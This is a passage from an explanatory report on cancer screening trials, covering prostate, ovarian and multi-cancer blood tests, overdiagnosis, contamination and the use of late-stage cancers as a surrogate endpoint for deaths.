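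The delay follows from how slowly most prostate cancers grow. Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis*, using a British trial that offered a single test. Without the test, at most a fifth of the cancers it found would have come to light within five years, and about 60% within ten. A man whose cancer would have caused symptoms in year eight might have died of it in year fifteen, so a trial that ends at ten years counts his diagnosis and treatment but not the death he avoided. Early results of a prostate trial therefore include most of the harm but little of the benefit.

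### When the control group gets tested too

The American PLCO trial, whose chest X-ray results appear in the lung cancer section, also tested PSA screening. It randomised 76,685 men aged 55 to 74 to usual care or to annual PSA tests for six years, with a physical examination of the prostate in each of the first four. Andriole, Crawford and colleagues (2012) reported the results after 13 years in *Prostate Cancer Screening in the Randomized Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial*. The screened group had 4,250 prostate cancers and 158 deaths from the disease, compared with 3,815 cancers and 145 deaths in the control group.

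However, many American doctors were already ordering the test, so many men in the control group got it too, a problem epidemiologists call contamination. Andriole and colleagues estimated that 52% of the controls were getting PSA tests by the last screening round, but *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial* (2016) used health questionnaires the men filled out to show that more than 80% had been tested within the previous three years.

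Suppose the test cuts deaths by 20% among men who have it, and everyone in the screened group has it. If 100 men in each group would have died without testing, 80 die in the screened group. If 80% of the control group are tested as well, 84 die there, and the measured reduction is about 5%. With some 300 prostate cancer deaths in total, PLCO had little chance of detecting that. It compared organised testing with haphazard testing and found no advantage for organised testing, so it provides little evidence on whether PSA testing is better than none. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* reports that after longer follow-up there were 7% fewer deaths in the screened group, a difference that could still be due to chance.

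*Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer screening?* cites modelling that reconciles the two trials by adjusting for contamination and other differences, giving a reduction of about 30% in deaths. Such models depend on many assumptions. Andriole and colleagues suggested that better treatment may explain some of the benefit in the European trial, ERSPC, because men in its screened group were more likely to have their cancer treated at an academic hospital.

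The British CAP trial had much less contamination, an estimated 10% to 15% of controls over ten years, but only about a third of the men invited for screening ended up with a valid test result. It randomised 573 family doctors' practices, with 415,357 eligible men aged 50 to 69, and invited the men at half of the practices to a single PSA test. After ten years there was no difference in prostate cancer deaths. Martin, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening and 15-Year Prostate Cancer Mortality*, reported that at 15 years 0.69% of the invited men and 0.78% of the control group had died of prostate cancer, or about one death prevented per 1,100 men invited. The effect on the men who had the test was presumably larger.

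In CAP, 23.2% of men in one group and 23.3% in the other died from any cause, and *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer* found no difference in overall deaths in any of five trials. This is unsurprising, because even a perfect test for prostate cancer could have lowered CAP's overall death rate by less than one percentage point.

ERSPC also shows how badly a comparison without randomisation can mislead. Of the men invited for testing, 17% never came. Over 20 years, 1.4% of these men died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.0% of the men who came at least once and 1.2% of the control group, according to *Prostate Cancer Mortality in Men not Attending a Population-based Screening Program*. Comparing attenders with non-attenders, as the Japanese neuroblastoma study did, would make testing appear to cut prostate cancer deaths by nearly 30%,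 about twice the reduction in the randomised comparison.

### How many of the cancers were harmless

Unlike the extra neuroblastomas, many of the extra prostate cancers would eventually have been diagnosed without screening. In ERSPC, the group invited to screening had 90% more diagnoses than the control group at nine years, but the excess fell to 41% at 16 years and 30% at 23 as more cancers were diagnosed in the control group.

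CAP allows a more direct estimate because it offered only one test and followed the men for 15 years. By then, 7.08% of the invited group and 6.94% of the control group had been diagnosed with prostate cancer. The single test had found cancer in 1.19% of the invited men. Brentnall and colleagues divided the 0.14-point difference between the groups by that 1.19% and estimated that about 12% of the cancers found by the test would not otherwise have been diagnosed within 15 years, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 27%.

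That calculation leaves out deaths from other causes, and because of these deaths, overdiagnosis depends on the patient as well as the tumour. A slow cancer that would cause symptoms in twelve years threatens a man of 50 but is probably irrelevant to a man of 80. Using English death rates, Brentnall and colleagues estimate that the chance that a cancer found by the test would have stayed hidden for 15 years is 16% for a man of 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. These figures may be too high, since some of the cancers would surface after 15 years. They may also be too low for men who have repeated tests, which tend to find cancers earlier in their growth.

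### MRI and active surveillance

The harm from overdiagnosis depends on what doctors do next. For most of the period these trials cover, a raised PSA level led straight to a biopsy, and a cancer diagnosis often led to surgery or radiotherapy. Both can leave a man incontinent or impotent. In PLCO, 40% of the men diagnosed in the screened group had their prostate removed.

Two changes have since reduced the harm. Doctors now often order an MRI scan after a raised PSA result and use it to decide who needs a biopsy. Randomised trials show that this approach finds fewer of the low-grade cancers most likely to be harmless. When a biopsy finds a low-risk cancer, many men choose active surveillance, which means regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses. In England and Wales, about 8% of men diagnosed with low-risk cancer had radical treatment in 2021.

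ERSPC's 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented therefore no longer mean 12 extra operations or courses of radiotherapy. A programme using MRI would probably cause fewer extra diagnoses, but ERSPC cannot show whether it would prevent as many deaths. Men under surveillance who are never treated still have years of appointments and the worry of living with cancer. Some guideline developers, including those in the European Union, now recommend PSA testing that depends on a man's risk. Largely because of overdiagnosis, many rich countries, including the United Kingdom, had not recommended testing all men by the time Brentnall and colleagues published their estimates in April 2026.

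## Ovarian cancer: earlier diagnosis without fewer deaths

Chest X-rays and the urine test for neuroblastoma found many extra early cancers but no fewer late ones, which largely explains why deaths did not fall. The result for ovarian cancer is harder to explain. In a British trial of more than 200,000 women, those given a yearly blood test were less likely to be diagnosed with the most advanced disease, but about as likely to die of ovarian cancer as those who were not screened.

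Ovarian cancer looks ideal for screening because five-year survival is much higher when it is diagnosed early. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, give a rate of more than 90% at stage I, when the cancer is confined to the ovaries or fallopian tubes. The rate is 27% at stage III, when it has spread through the abdomen, and 13% at stage IV, when it has reached distant organs. Doctors diagnose 58% of patients at stage III or IV. If a test could find those cancers at stage I, and the women then did as well as other stage I patients, most would survive at least five years.

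The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) tested this. It invited 1.24 million postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74, and 202,638 joined between 2001 and 2005. A computer randomly assigned a quarter to a yearly blood test, a quarter to a yearly ultrasound scan through the vagina, and half to no screening. Testing continued until the end of 2011. The screened women attended about 80% of their appointments and typically had eight yearly tests.

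### Reading each woman's trend

The blood test measured CA-125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. Healthy women have it too, at levels that vary from woman to woman, so a single cut-off works badly. A cut-off of 35 units, for example, would clear a woman whose level had climbed from 8 to 30, but would flag a healthy woman every year if her level was always 40. The American PLCO trial, which included 78,216 women, used a single cut-off for CA-125 together with ultrasound. Screening changed neither the stage at which doctors found ovarian cancers nor the number of deaths.

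UKCTOCS used a computer program called the risk of ovarian cancer algorithm (ROCA). In a woman who develops the disease, CA-125 typically stays near her own baseline and then rises. The program estimated each woman's risk by checking her series of results for that rise. Women at normal risk came back a year later. Those at intermediate risk, about 15% a year, had another blood test after three months. The 2% or so at high risk had a blood test and an ultrasound scan within six weeks. Doctors then examined the women whose results stayed abnormal and decided whether to operate.

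Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016), in *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial*, reported that this approach caught 84% of the ovarian cancers diagnosed within a year of a test, compared with 73% for yearly ultrasound. It also led to fewer unnecessary operations. After a positive blood-test result, surgeons found cancer in 212 women and normal or benign tissue in 488, so three in ten operations found cancer. In the ultrasound group, the figures were 164 and 1,634, or about one in eleven. About 3% of the women who had an unnecessary operation had a complication from it.

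### The hopeful analysis of 2015

Jacobs and colleagues counted deaths up to the end of 2014, when the median follow-up was 11.1 years. By then 0.29% of the women in the blood-test group had died of ovarian cancer, compared with 0.34% of those who were not screened, a 15% reduction. The confidence interval ran from a 30% reduction to a 3% increase, so the trial had not shown a benefit on its primary endpoint under the planned analysis.

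The researchers had reasons to expect a reduction in deaths to appear later. A woman who dies of ovarian cancer in the second year of a trial probably had the disease when she enrolled, and screening can do little for her. Prostate screening had also taken years to show an effect. In UKCTOCS the estimated reduction in deaths was 8% during the first seven years and 23% during the next seven. When the researchers left out women whose CA-125 pattern suggested their cancer had started before they joined, the overall reduction was 20% and statistically significant. The reduction was also significant in an analysis that gave more weight to later deaths, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

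Each of these analyses was defensible, but running several made it more likely that one would produce a good result by chance. The researchers also ran an analysis that included cancers of the peritoneum (the lining of the abdomen), which resemble ovarian cancer and which pathologists now mostly classify with it. This shrank the reduction from 15% to 11%, but it got less attention.

Jacobs and colleagues said that the findings "renew hope", estimated that screening 641 women for up to 14 years would prevent one death, and asked for longer follow-up before anyone drew firm conclusions. Economists were already projecting the benefit over a lifetime. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* calculated that the blood test was not worth its cost on the results so far, because the harms outweighed the benefit, but that it would cost a modest £8,864 per year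 of healthy life gained if the benefit continued.

### The final result

For the final analysis, the trial team replaced its statistical test, which worked best if screening had the same effect every year. *UKCTOCS update* (Burnell, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) explains that the new test could detect an early, constant or delayed benefit. Twelve outside experts advised on the change, and most supported it.

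Menon and colleagues followed the women until June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after they joined. By then, ovarian cancer had killed 296 of the 50,625 women in the blood-test group, 291 of the 50,623 in the ultrasound group and 619 of the 101,314 with no screening. The table shows the death rates for the blood-test and no-screening groups. The percentages in the last column also allow for how long the researchers followed each woman.

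| Per 100,000 women | No screening | Yearly blood test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I cancers | 209 | 306 | +47% |
| Stage II cancers | 72 | 83 | +16% |
| Stage III cancers | 503 | 478 | −4% |
| Stage IV cancers | 205 | 154 | −25% |
| All ovarian cancers | 1,003 | 1,031 | +4% |
| Deaths from ovarian cancer | 611 | 585 | −4% |

The increase in stage I and the fall in stage IV were statistically significant, but the 4% fall in deaths was not. The data are consistent with anything from a 17% reduction in deaths to a 10% increase. Ultrasound made no difference to the stage of the cancers and no significant difference to deaths. Jacobs and colleagues had hoped the gap in deaths would widen over time, but it did not. From 2015 onwards, the death rate was 5% higher in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, a difference well within the range of chance.

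Menon and colleagues concluded that general screening for ovarian cancer could not be recommended. This conclusion went against the financial interests of Menon and Jacobs, who both held shares in the company with the licence to ROCA. Jacobs had also co-invented ROCA and was entitled to royalties.

### Why deaths did not fall

The total number of ovarian cancers was almost the same with screening as without it, so overdiagnosis, the most likely reason for the extra early tumours in the Mayo lung trial, explains little here. Most of the extra stage I cancers would presumably have been found later without screening, so this was a real stage shift.

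The shift to earlier diagnosis was also small. Half of the ovarian cancers in the unscreened women were at stage III, where 77% of patients died, and screening barely changed the number of stage III cancers. Stage III and IV cancers together fell by 10%, which could have been chance. Menon and colleagues point to an analysis of breast screening trials in which deaths did not fall unless late-stage cancers fell by at least 10%. Where late-stage cancers fell by 20% or more, deaths fell by 28% on average.

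The cancers that the blood test moved to an early stage may also have been unusually dangerous. Of the women with stage I cancer, 15% died in the blood-test group (23 of 155) and 9% in the unscreened group (20 of 212). Per 100,000 women enrolled, the blood-test group had about 60 fewer deaths from cancers found at stage III or IV but about 34 more from cancers found at stage I or II, which offset more than half of the apparent gain. Chance may have exaggerated this because the numbers are small, but Menon and colleagues think these cancers probably had a poor outlook from the start, which earlier treatment did not change. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* calls such tumours "born to be bad".

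Another possibility is that the test worked but doctors could not act on it quickly enough. Modelling suggests that most stage I tumours of the aggressive type are between 0.4 and 1.3 centimetres across, too small for ultrasound to show reliably. A woman with rising CA-125 and a normal scan might wait for more tests while the cancer spread. Menon and colleagues say in hindsight that the follow-up tests could have been faster and the trial could have encouraged doctors to intervene on rising CA-125 alone.

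The trial counted deaths for eight and a half years after testing stopped, and cancers that started in those years could have diluted any benefit from screening. However, the estimated effect was the same at 15 years as at 18, and dilution cannot explain why the primary analysis found no significant benefit in 2015. Treatment has also improved since 2011. Better surgery and drugs might do more for women diagnosed early, but they also help women with advanced disease, so nobody knows whether the same test would save more lives today.

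The result also matters for campaigns that urge women to report symptoms sooner. The trial's tests mostly found cancer in women who had no symptoms that would have alerted a doctor. Menon and colleagues argue that if finding the disease before symptoms did not reduce deaths, finding it slightly sooner after symptoms begin is unlikely to.

### Late-stage cancers as a substitute for deaths

Menon and colleagues concluded from UKCTOCS that trials of ovarian screening must use deaths as the primary endpoint. But UKCTOCS took almost 20 years from its first recruit to its final result, and a blood test may be obsolete long before such a trial ends. Late-stage cancers appear sooner than deaths and are more numerous, so a trial that counts them can be shorter and smaller. For this reason, NHS-Galleri, an English trial of a blood test for many cancers, used late-stage cancers as its primary endpoint.

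A surrogate endpoint is useful only if an intervention's effect on it predicts the effect on the outcome that matters. A correlation between the two is not enough. Patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, but some drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths. Similarly, patients with late-stage cancer do worse, but researchers disagree about whether a screening test that reduces late-stage cancers also reduces deaths, and by how much.

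Researchers have tried to answer this question by pooling past trials. They plot each trial as a point, with its effect on late-stage cancers on one axis and its effect on deaths on the other, and calculate the correlation. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

Two 2024 analyses reached different conclusions about whether a fall in late-stage cancers predicts a fall in cancer deaths. *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality* (Dai, Georg Luebeck and colleagues) pooled 33 trials and found that it does. Five of its seven authors worked for GRAIL, the company that makes the Galleri test. *Cancer Stage Compared with Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Feng, Robbins and colleagues) analysed about 40 trials, many of them the same, and found that the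 answer depended on the cancer. Each further 10-percentage-point reduction in late-stage ovarian cancer was associated with a further 11.5-point reduction in deaths, compared with 4 points for bowel cancer and about 3 for breast cancer. *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* (The Cancer Letter, 2024) quotes Hilary Robbins as saying "Probably not" on whether a fall in late-stage cancers in a multi-cancer trial would reveal anything about deaths.

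Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025), in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, searched more widely and found 57 trials, some of which tested more than one kind of screening. The overall correlation was 0.69 (uncertainty range 0.47 to 0.84). It was 0.91 for lung cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.58 for bowel cancer.

Rebolj and colleagues traced much of the earlier disagreement to choices the two teams made. Feng's team defined late-stage as stage III or IV for every cancer, while Dai's included stage II for breast cancer. Stage III and IV breast cancers are a small minority and disproportionately affect women who skip their mammograms, so part of the benefit of screening probably comes from reducing stage II cancers. Dai's team also used the latest available death counts, while Feng's used earlier ones. Rebolj and colleagues said both teams focused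 too much on single correlation figures and neglected the wide uncertainty around them.

Liver cancer was the clearest failure. A trial in Qidong, China, assigned 5,581 people at high risk either to repeated blood tests or to a control group tested once. Repeated testing cut late-stage liver cancers by 46%, but deaths from the disease were 1% higher than in the control group. Even patients with stage I tumours had very poor survival, and fewer than 10% of all patients lived two years, so earlier diagnosis helped very little. (The trial's researchers, using a different analysis, estimated a 17% reduction in deaths, which could have been due to chance.) In Shanghai, a trial that combined a blood test with ultrasound cut late-stage liver cancers by 47% and deaths by 37%. Judged only by their late-stage results, the two programmes would have seemed equally effective.

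Rebolj and colleagues also tested late-stage results as forecasts by checking whether each trial's effect on deaths fell inside the uncertainty range for its effect on late-stage cancers. It did in 56 of 61 comparisons, including UKCTOCS. After about 11 years, the blood-test group in UKCTOCS had 17% fewer late-stage cancers, with a range from 1% to 30%. That range includes both the 15% reduction in deaths seen at the time and the final figure of 4%, which may be no benefit at all. If late-stage cancers had been the primary endpoint, UKCTOCS would have narrowly succeeded in 2015 under the usual 5% test, without correction for the trial's two screening groups.

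### Count the cancers, not the percentage

The correlation of 0.69 is for the incidence of late-stage cancer among everyone in the trial group. Cirillo warned against a different measure, the proportion of diagnosed cancers that are late-stage. Rebolj and colleagues found that this proportion had a correlation with deaths of only 0.30, and 0.21 for bowel cancer.

The two measures gave very different results in the British prostate trial CAP. Men invited for a PSA test had just as many high-grade cancers, those that look most aggressive under the microscope, as men in the control group. But the test also found many low-grade cancers, so the proportion that were high-grade was 37% lower. This lower proportion was very misleading, because deaths after ten years hardly differed between the groups, in line with the similar incidence of high-grade cancer. Rebolj and colleagues recommend that screening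 trials never use the proportion as an endpoint, even a secondary one.

### Why the correlation settles so little

To find out how well a correlation of 0.69 supports using incidence as a surrogate, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated screening trials with sizes and cancer rates similar to those of the real trials. They controlled whether the surrogate worked.

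When simulated screening reduced deaths entirely by reducing advanced cancers, making that reduction a perfect surrogate, the average correlation was only 0.61. Deaths are rare in any one trial, so chance weakens the correlation. When screening found cancers at an earlier stage without saving anyone, making the surrogate worthless, the correlation was still 0.41, and it was 0.67 with figures based on lung cancer. When screening affected neither stage nor deaths, the overall correlation was 0.63, slightly higher than for the perfect surrogate.

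Chance differences between the randomised groups explain this odd result. If a trial tests a useless screening test and the screened group happens to include fewer people who were going to get advanced cancer, that group will have fewer advanced cancers and also fewer deaths. In another trial the screened group may happen to include more such people, and both numbers will be higher. When deaths are plotted against advanced cancers for many such trials, the points slope upwards, although the test had no effect in any of them.

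In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically that this happens whenever late-stage patients are more likely to die than early-stage ones. They also simulated sets of ten trials, each with 20,000 people per group, in which screening had no effect. In 94 of 100 sets, the link between late-stage cancers and deaths was still significant by the usual statistical test.

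Long and colleagues then looked again at ovarian cancer, for which Feng's team had reported a correlation of 0.99 based on four points. Two came from UKCTOCS, one for each type of screening, and both used the same control group, so a chance excess of deaths among the controls would have moved both points in the same direction. A third came from a small pilot trial with 27 ovarian cancer deaths, and the fourth from PLCO. For each of the three larger comparisons, Long and colleagues could not rule out that screening had no effect on deaths. A correlation from such data provides almost no evidence about whether the surrogate works.

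The size of the effects is somewhat better evidence. Across the 57 trials that Rebolj and colleagues pooled, screening reduced late-stage cancers by 13% on average and deaths by 12%. If late-stage cancer were a worthless surrogate for death, deaths should not have fallen at all. But most of the trials were for breast, bowel and lung cancer, and most of the tests looked for a tumour or bleeding. Their average is a weak guide to a new blood test or to a cancer that no trial has covered.

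UKCTOCS does not rule out advanced cancers as a surrogate for deaths either. In the simulations based on ovarian cancer, a trial of an effective test had an 80% chance of showing a significant fall in advanced cancers but only a 47% chance of showing one in deaths. Many trials would therefore have results like those of UKCTOCS even if the surrogate were perfect. In 2024, Webb and colleagues, including Menon, similarly considered the trial little evidence for or against the surrogate, because its uncertainty ranges for late-stage cancers and for deaths overlap so much. That claim is much weaker than the lesson Menon and colleagues had drawn three years earlier, and it fits the data better.

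Sasieni is the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri and a paid member of GRAIL's scientific advisory board, and therefore has an interest in the surrogate being acceptable. But the simulations do not obviously favour the surrogate, since they undermine the main statistical arguments both for and against it.

### From fewer late cancers to fewer deaths

How many deaths should a fall in advanced cancers prevent? Sasieni and colleagues give a formula for the case in which the surrogate works perfectly. It assumes that screening moves some cancers from advanced to early, and that the patients then have the same chance of dying as anyone else with early cancer:

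Ratio of deaths = [θ × Pa × Fa + (Pe + (1 − θ) × Pa) × Fe] ÷ [Pa × Fa + Pe × Fe]

Pa and Pe are the shares of the control group who get advanced and early cancer. Fa and Fe are the shares of those patients who die of the cancer. θ is the number of advanced cancers with screening divided by the number without it, so 15% fewer advanced cancers means θ = 0.85. The formula's numerator gives the deaths with screening, and its denominator gives the deaths without it.

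For ovarian cancer, Sasieni and colleagues assume that 70% of patients with advanced disease and 25% of those with early disease die, and that there are 0.4 early cases for each advanced one. A control group with 1,000 advanced cancers and 400 early ones would then have 700 + 100 = 800 deaths. If screening found 15% of the advanced cancers early instead, the screened group would have 850 advanced cancers, 550 early ones and 595 + 137.5 = 732.5 deaths, about 8% fewer.

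The same calculation with their figures for other cancers gives very different answers:

| | Die if advanced | Die if early | Early cases per advanced case | Fewer deaths if advanced cancers fall by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 13% |
| Ovary | 70% | 25% | 0.4 | 8% |
| Liver | 95% | 85% | 0.75 | 1% |

For lung cancer, almost all the benefit of earlier diagnosis carries through to fewer deaths, because early diagnosis greatly improves the outlook. For liver cancer almost none does, as the Qidong trial found. Sasieni and colleagues chose the figures to resemble past trials, not to forecast new ones, and better treatment has since made several cancers less deadly.

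On these figures, the 10% fall in stage III and IV cancers in UKCTOCS should reduce deaths by about 6%. The observed reduction was 4%, and the trial was far too small to distinguish 6% from zero. Its planners had designed it to detect a 30% reduction, which, according to the formula, would have required the blood test to eliminate more than half of all advanced ovarian cancers.

Even 6% may be optimistic, because it assumes that a cancer found early by a test is no more dangerous than one found early through symptoms. If the cancers that screening moves to an early stage have a risk of death halfway between early and advanced disease, a 15% cut in advanced ovarian cancers prevents about 4% of deaths. If their risk stays at the 70% of advanced disease, it prevents none. The higher death rate among women with stage I cancer in the blood-test group suggests the true figure may lie in between.

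Sasieni and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for blood tests that look for tumour DNA, because aggressive tumours tend to release more of it. Researchers can check this without waiting for a mortality trial by running the new test on patients at diagnosis and comparing the survival of those whose early cancers it detects with that of those whose early cancers it misses. Sasieni and colleagues propose this as one of several checks to run alongside a trial, which would still report deaths.

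The time saved by using late-stage cancers as a surrogate for deaths also varies. It could be many years for prostate cancer, but the link between late-stage cancers and deaths is weak for that disease in the pooled trials. The link is strongest for lung cancer, but the surrogate saves little time there because lung cancer usually kills soon after an advanced diagnosis. Ovarian cancer is closer to lung cancer in this respect. Among the unscreened women in UKCTOCS who died of ovarian cancer by 2014, the median time from joining the trial to diagnosis was six years, and the median time from diagnosis to death was 2.3 years.

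## Galleri: a machine-learning blood test for many cancers

Galleri, the blood test in the NHS-Galleri trial, looks for signs of more than 50 kinds of cancer in a single sample, whereas UKCTOCS tracked one protein to find one cancer. The American company GRAIL has sold Galleri on prescription since 2021. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved it, but the US government lets laboratories sell certain tests of their own without approval. Buyers typically pay $700 or more themselves, according to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). GRAIL (2026) reported selling more than 185,000 tests in 2025.

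Testing for many cancers at once eases the base-rate problem, because all cancers together are much more common than any single one. In NHS-Galleri, doctors diagnosed cancer in 1.6% of participants within a year of the first blood sample. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* that the first round of testing produced 419 correct flags and 303 false alarms.

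### Reading chemical tags on loose DNA

Cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood when they die. Nearly all of these fragments come from healthy cells, but tumours shed some too. Galleri tells them apart by methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to particular points along the DNA. The tags help determine which genes a cell uses, so they differ between a liver cell and a lung cell even though the genes are the same. Cancer cells gain some tags and lose others. In comments to the FDA, GRAIL explained that the patterns can therefore show whether a cancer is present and which organ it came from.

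The laboratory treats the loose DNA with a chemical that alters untagged points and leaves tagged ones alone, so that a sequencing machine can distinguish them. The machine reads fragments from about 100,000 regions of the genome where the tags are most informative. Software then scores how closely the sample's fragments resemble those of cancer patients. If the score is above a fixed cut-off, the result is "cancer signal detected", and the software compares the tag pattern with those of different organs to name one or two likely origins.

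GRAIL's researchers trained the software, a type of program called a classifier, on blood samples from people with known cancers and people without cancer until it could separate the two groups. They didn't write rules for what a cancer's tags look like. They also had to choose the cut-off. A lower one would catch more cancers but flag more healthy people, so GRAIL set it high. If Galleri had wrongly flagged 1% of the healthy people in the first round of the English trial, there would have been almost 700 false alarms, compared with the 420 cancers it found.

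A classifier cannot detect a cancer if the blood sample contains none of its DNA. Small tumours shed little DNA, and some kinds of cancer shed little even when they are larger. The test is more dependable at predicting the organ involved than at detecting cancer, at least for the cancers it finds. Over the three rounds of the English trial, the first prediction was right for 815 of 937 cancers (87%), and one of the first two was right for 92.5%. Doctors need this prediction because an abnormal blood sample does not otherwise show them where to look.

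### Why sensitivity fell from study to study

GRAIL first tested the finished product in the Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas (CCGA), a case-control study. According to *Clinical implementation of multi-cancer early detection tests* (2026), the analysis covered 4,077 people, of whom 2,823 had cancer. *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (Klein, Richards and colleagues, 2021) reported a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 51.5%.

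The test detected 17% of stage I cancers, 40% of stage II, 77% of stage III and 90% of stage IV. It was best at finding cancers that had already spread, and the overall detection rate depended on the proportion of patients the researchers had recruited at each stage.

PATHFINDER 2 tested Galleri in the people it is meant for, adults aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer, in the United States and Canada. Among the roughly 32,000 participants with a year of follow-up, Galleri flagged 287, and doctors found cancer in 173 of them. NHS-Galleri repeated the test every year for three years. The table gives sensitivity for all cancers and for 12 kinds that cause more than 60% of cancer deaths: lung, bowel, pancreas, liver and bile duct, stomach, oesophagus, ovary, bladder, anus, head and neck, lymphoma and myeloma.

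| | Sensitivity, all cancers | Sensitivity, 12 deadly cancers | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCGA (known patients) | 51.5% | 76.3% | Depends on base rate |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 39.3% | 69.8% | 60.3% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 1 | 37.2% | 63.4% | 58.0% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 2 | 27.1% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| NHS-Galleri, round 3 | 26.7% | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| Study data in the FDA's review | About 30% | | More than 66% |

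The first drop comes from the spectrum effect. The patients in CCGA had already been diagnosed, often because their tumours had grown large enough to cause symptoms. In PATHFINDER 2 the participants felt well, and some were diagnosed with cancer many months after giving blood, so their tumours would have been smaller when they were tested. Other tests have lost accuracy in the same way. Slides from a 2023 FDA meeting compared two studies of a stool test, one in people already diagnosed and one in people attending for screening. Sensitivity was lower in the screening study, at 92% compared with 98% for bowel cancer and 42% compared with 57% for advanced precancerous growths.

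Within NHS-Galleri, sensitivity fell again after the first round. The first test of any population finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed for years. By the second test, doctors have removed many of them, and the remaining cancers are either new or of a kind the first test missed. The later figures therefore apply to someone who buys the test every year, and they show that Galleri misses almost three out of four cancers.

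The misses are not all equally serious. Sensitivity ranged from 89% for cancers of the liver and bile duct to 2.5% for melanoma, a skin cancer. Of the 2,114 cancers that Galleri missed in the three rounds, 713 were prostate cancers, and finding more of those would have brought more overdiagnosis. But it also missed 126 lung cancers while finding 127, and 130 bowel cancers while finding 186. A clear result says little about whether a person has an early cancer, since about two-thirds of the missed cancers were at stage I or II when doctors found them. (Neal and colleagues did not calculate sensitivity by stage, because a cancer can advance between the blood test and the diagnosis.)

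The figures in the FDA's review probably differ for another reason, a change in the test. GRAIL now sells a newer version than the one used in the two large studies. The review's figures include fewer cancers found than in the published first round and a larger share of correct flags, as a stricter cut-off would produce. At the review's rates, the test would have found about 340 cancers instead of 419 in the first round of NHS-Galleri, with about 175 false alarms instead of 303. The review's 30% happens to match the average over all three English rounds (30.7%), but GRAIL's application covered only the first.

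Specificity stayed between 99.5% and 99.6% in every round. If the errors were independent, about 4% of healthy people would have a false alarm in ten yearly tests, a tenth of the figure for mammography. Some of the false alarms were cancers that doctors could not yet find. Of the 303 people with a false alarm in the first round, 54 were diagnosed with cancer over the next two rounds, 44 of them in an organ the test had indicated. The other ten are about the number expected among any 300 people of that age over two years.

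### Three years of testing in England

Sensitivity and predictive value belong to the second level of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. NHS-Galleri was meant to provide higher-level evidence by showing whether testing changes the stage at which cancers are diagnosed. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* notes that no earlier screening trial had used late-stage cancers as its primary endpoint, so researchers have little experience judging how large a reduction matters.

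The organisers invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England, and 142,826 agreed to take part. Nurses took blood from 142,250 participants in mobile clinics. A random half, 71,122 people, had their samples tested, and the other 71,128 had theirs stored. The organisers invited everyone back after one year and again after two, and 88% to 89% of each group gave the third sample. Participants learned their result only if it was positive, and the trial nurses then referred them to the health service's urgent cancer clinics. GRAIL paid for the trial and was responsible for its design and analysis, working with a Cancer Research UK trials unit. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*.

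The primary endpoint was the combined rate of stage III and IV cancers among the 12 deadly kinds, which the planners had projected would fall by about 20%. By July 2025, at least a year after each participant's last scheduled test, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group had such a diagnosis. The rate was 3% higher in the tested group (rate ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.14). The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is hard to reconcile with a reduction larger than about 8% over this period.

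The numbers at each stage explain what happened. They cover the 12 cancers and differ by a few cases from the primary analysis, which counted people by their first qualifying diagnosis.

| Stage at diagnosis | Tested group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |
| All, including unknown stage | 1,421 | 1,298 | +123 |

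The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers, but the increase in stage III cancers was larger than the decrease in stage IV. The balance also changed from round to round. In the next table, a figure below 1 means fewer cancers in the tested group, and the brackets show the 95% interval.

| | Stage III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
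| Round 2 | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Round 3 | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |
| Whole trial | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |

The tested group also had fewer emergency diagnoses, such as those made when a patient arrives at hospital with a blocked bowel. It had 225, which is 21% fewer than the 286 in the control group. People whose cancer is found in an emergency tend to die sooner than others with the same cancer at the same stage, so the result is encouraging, but emergency diagnoses are another surrogate for deaths.

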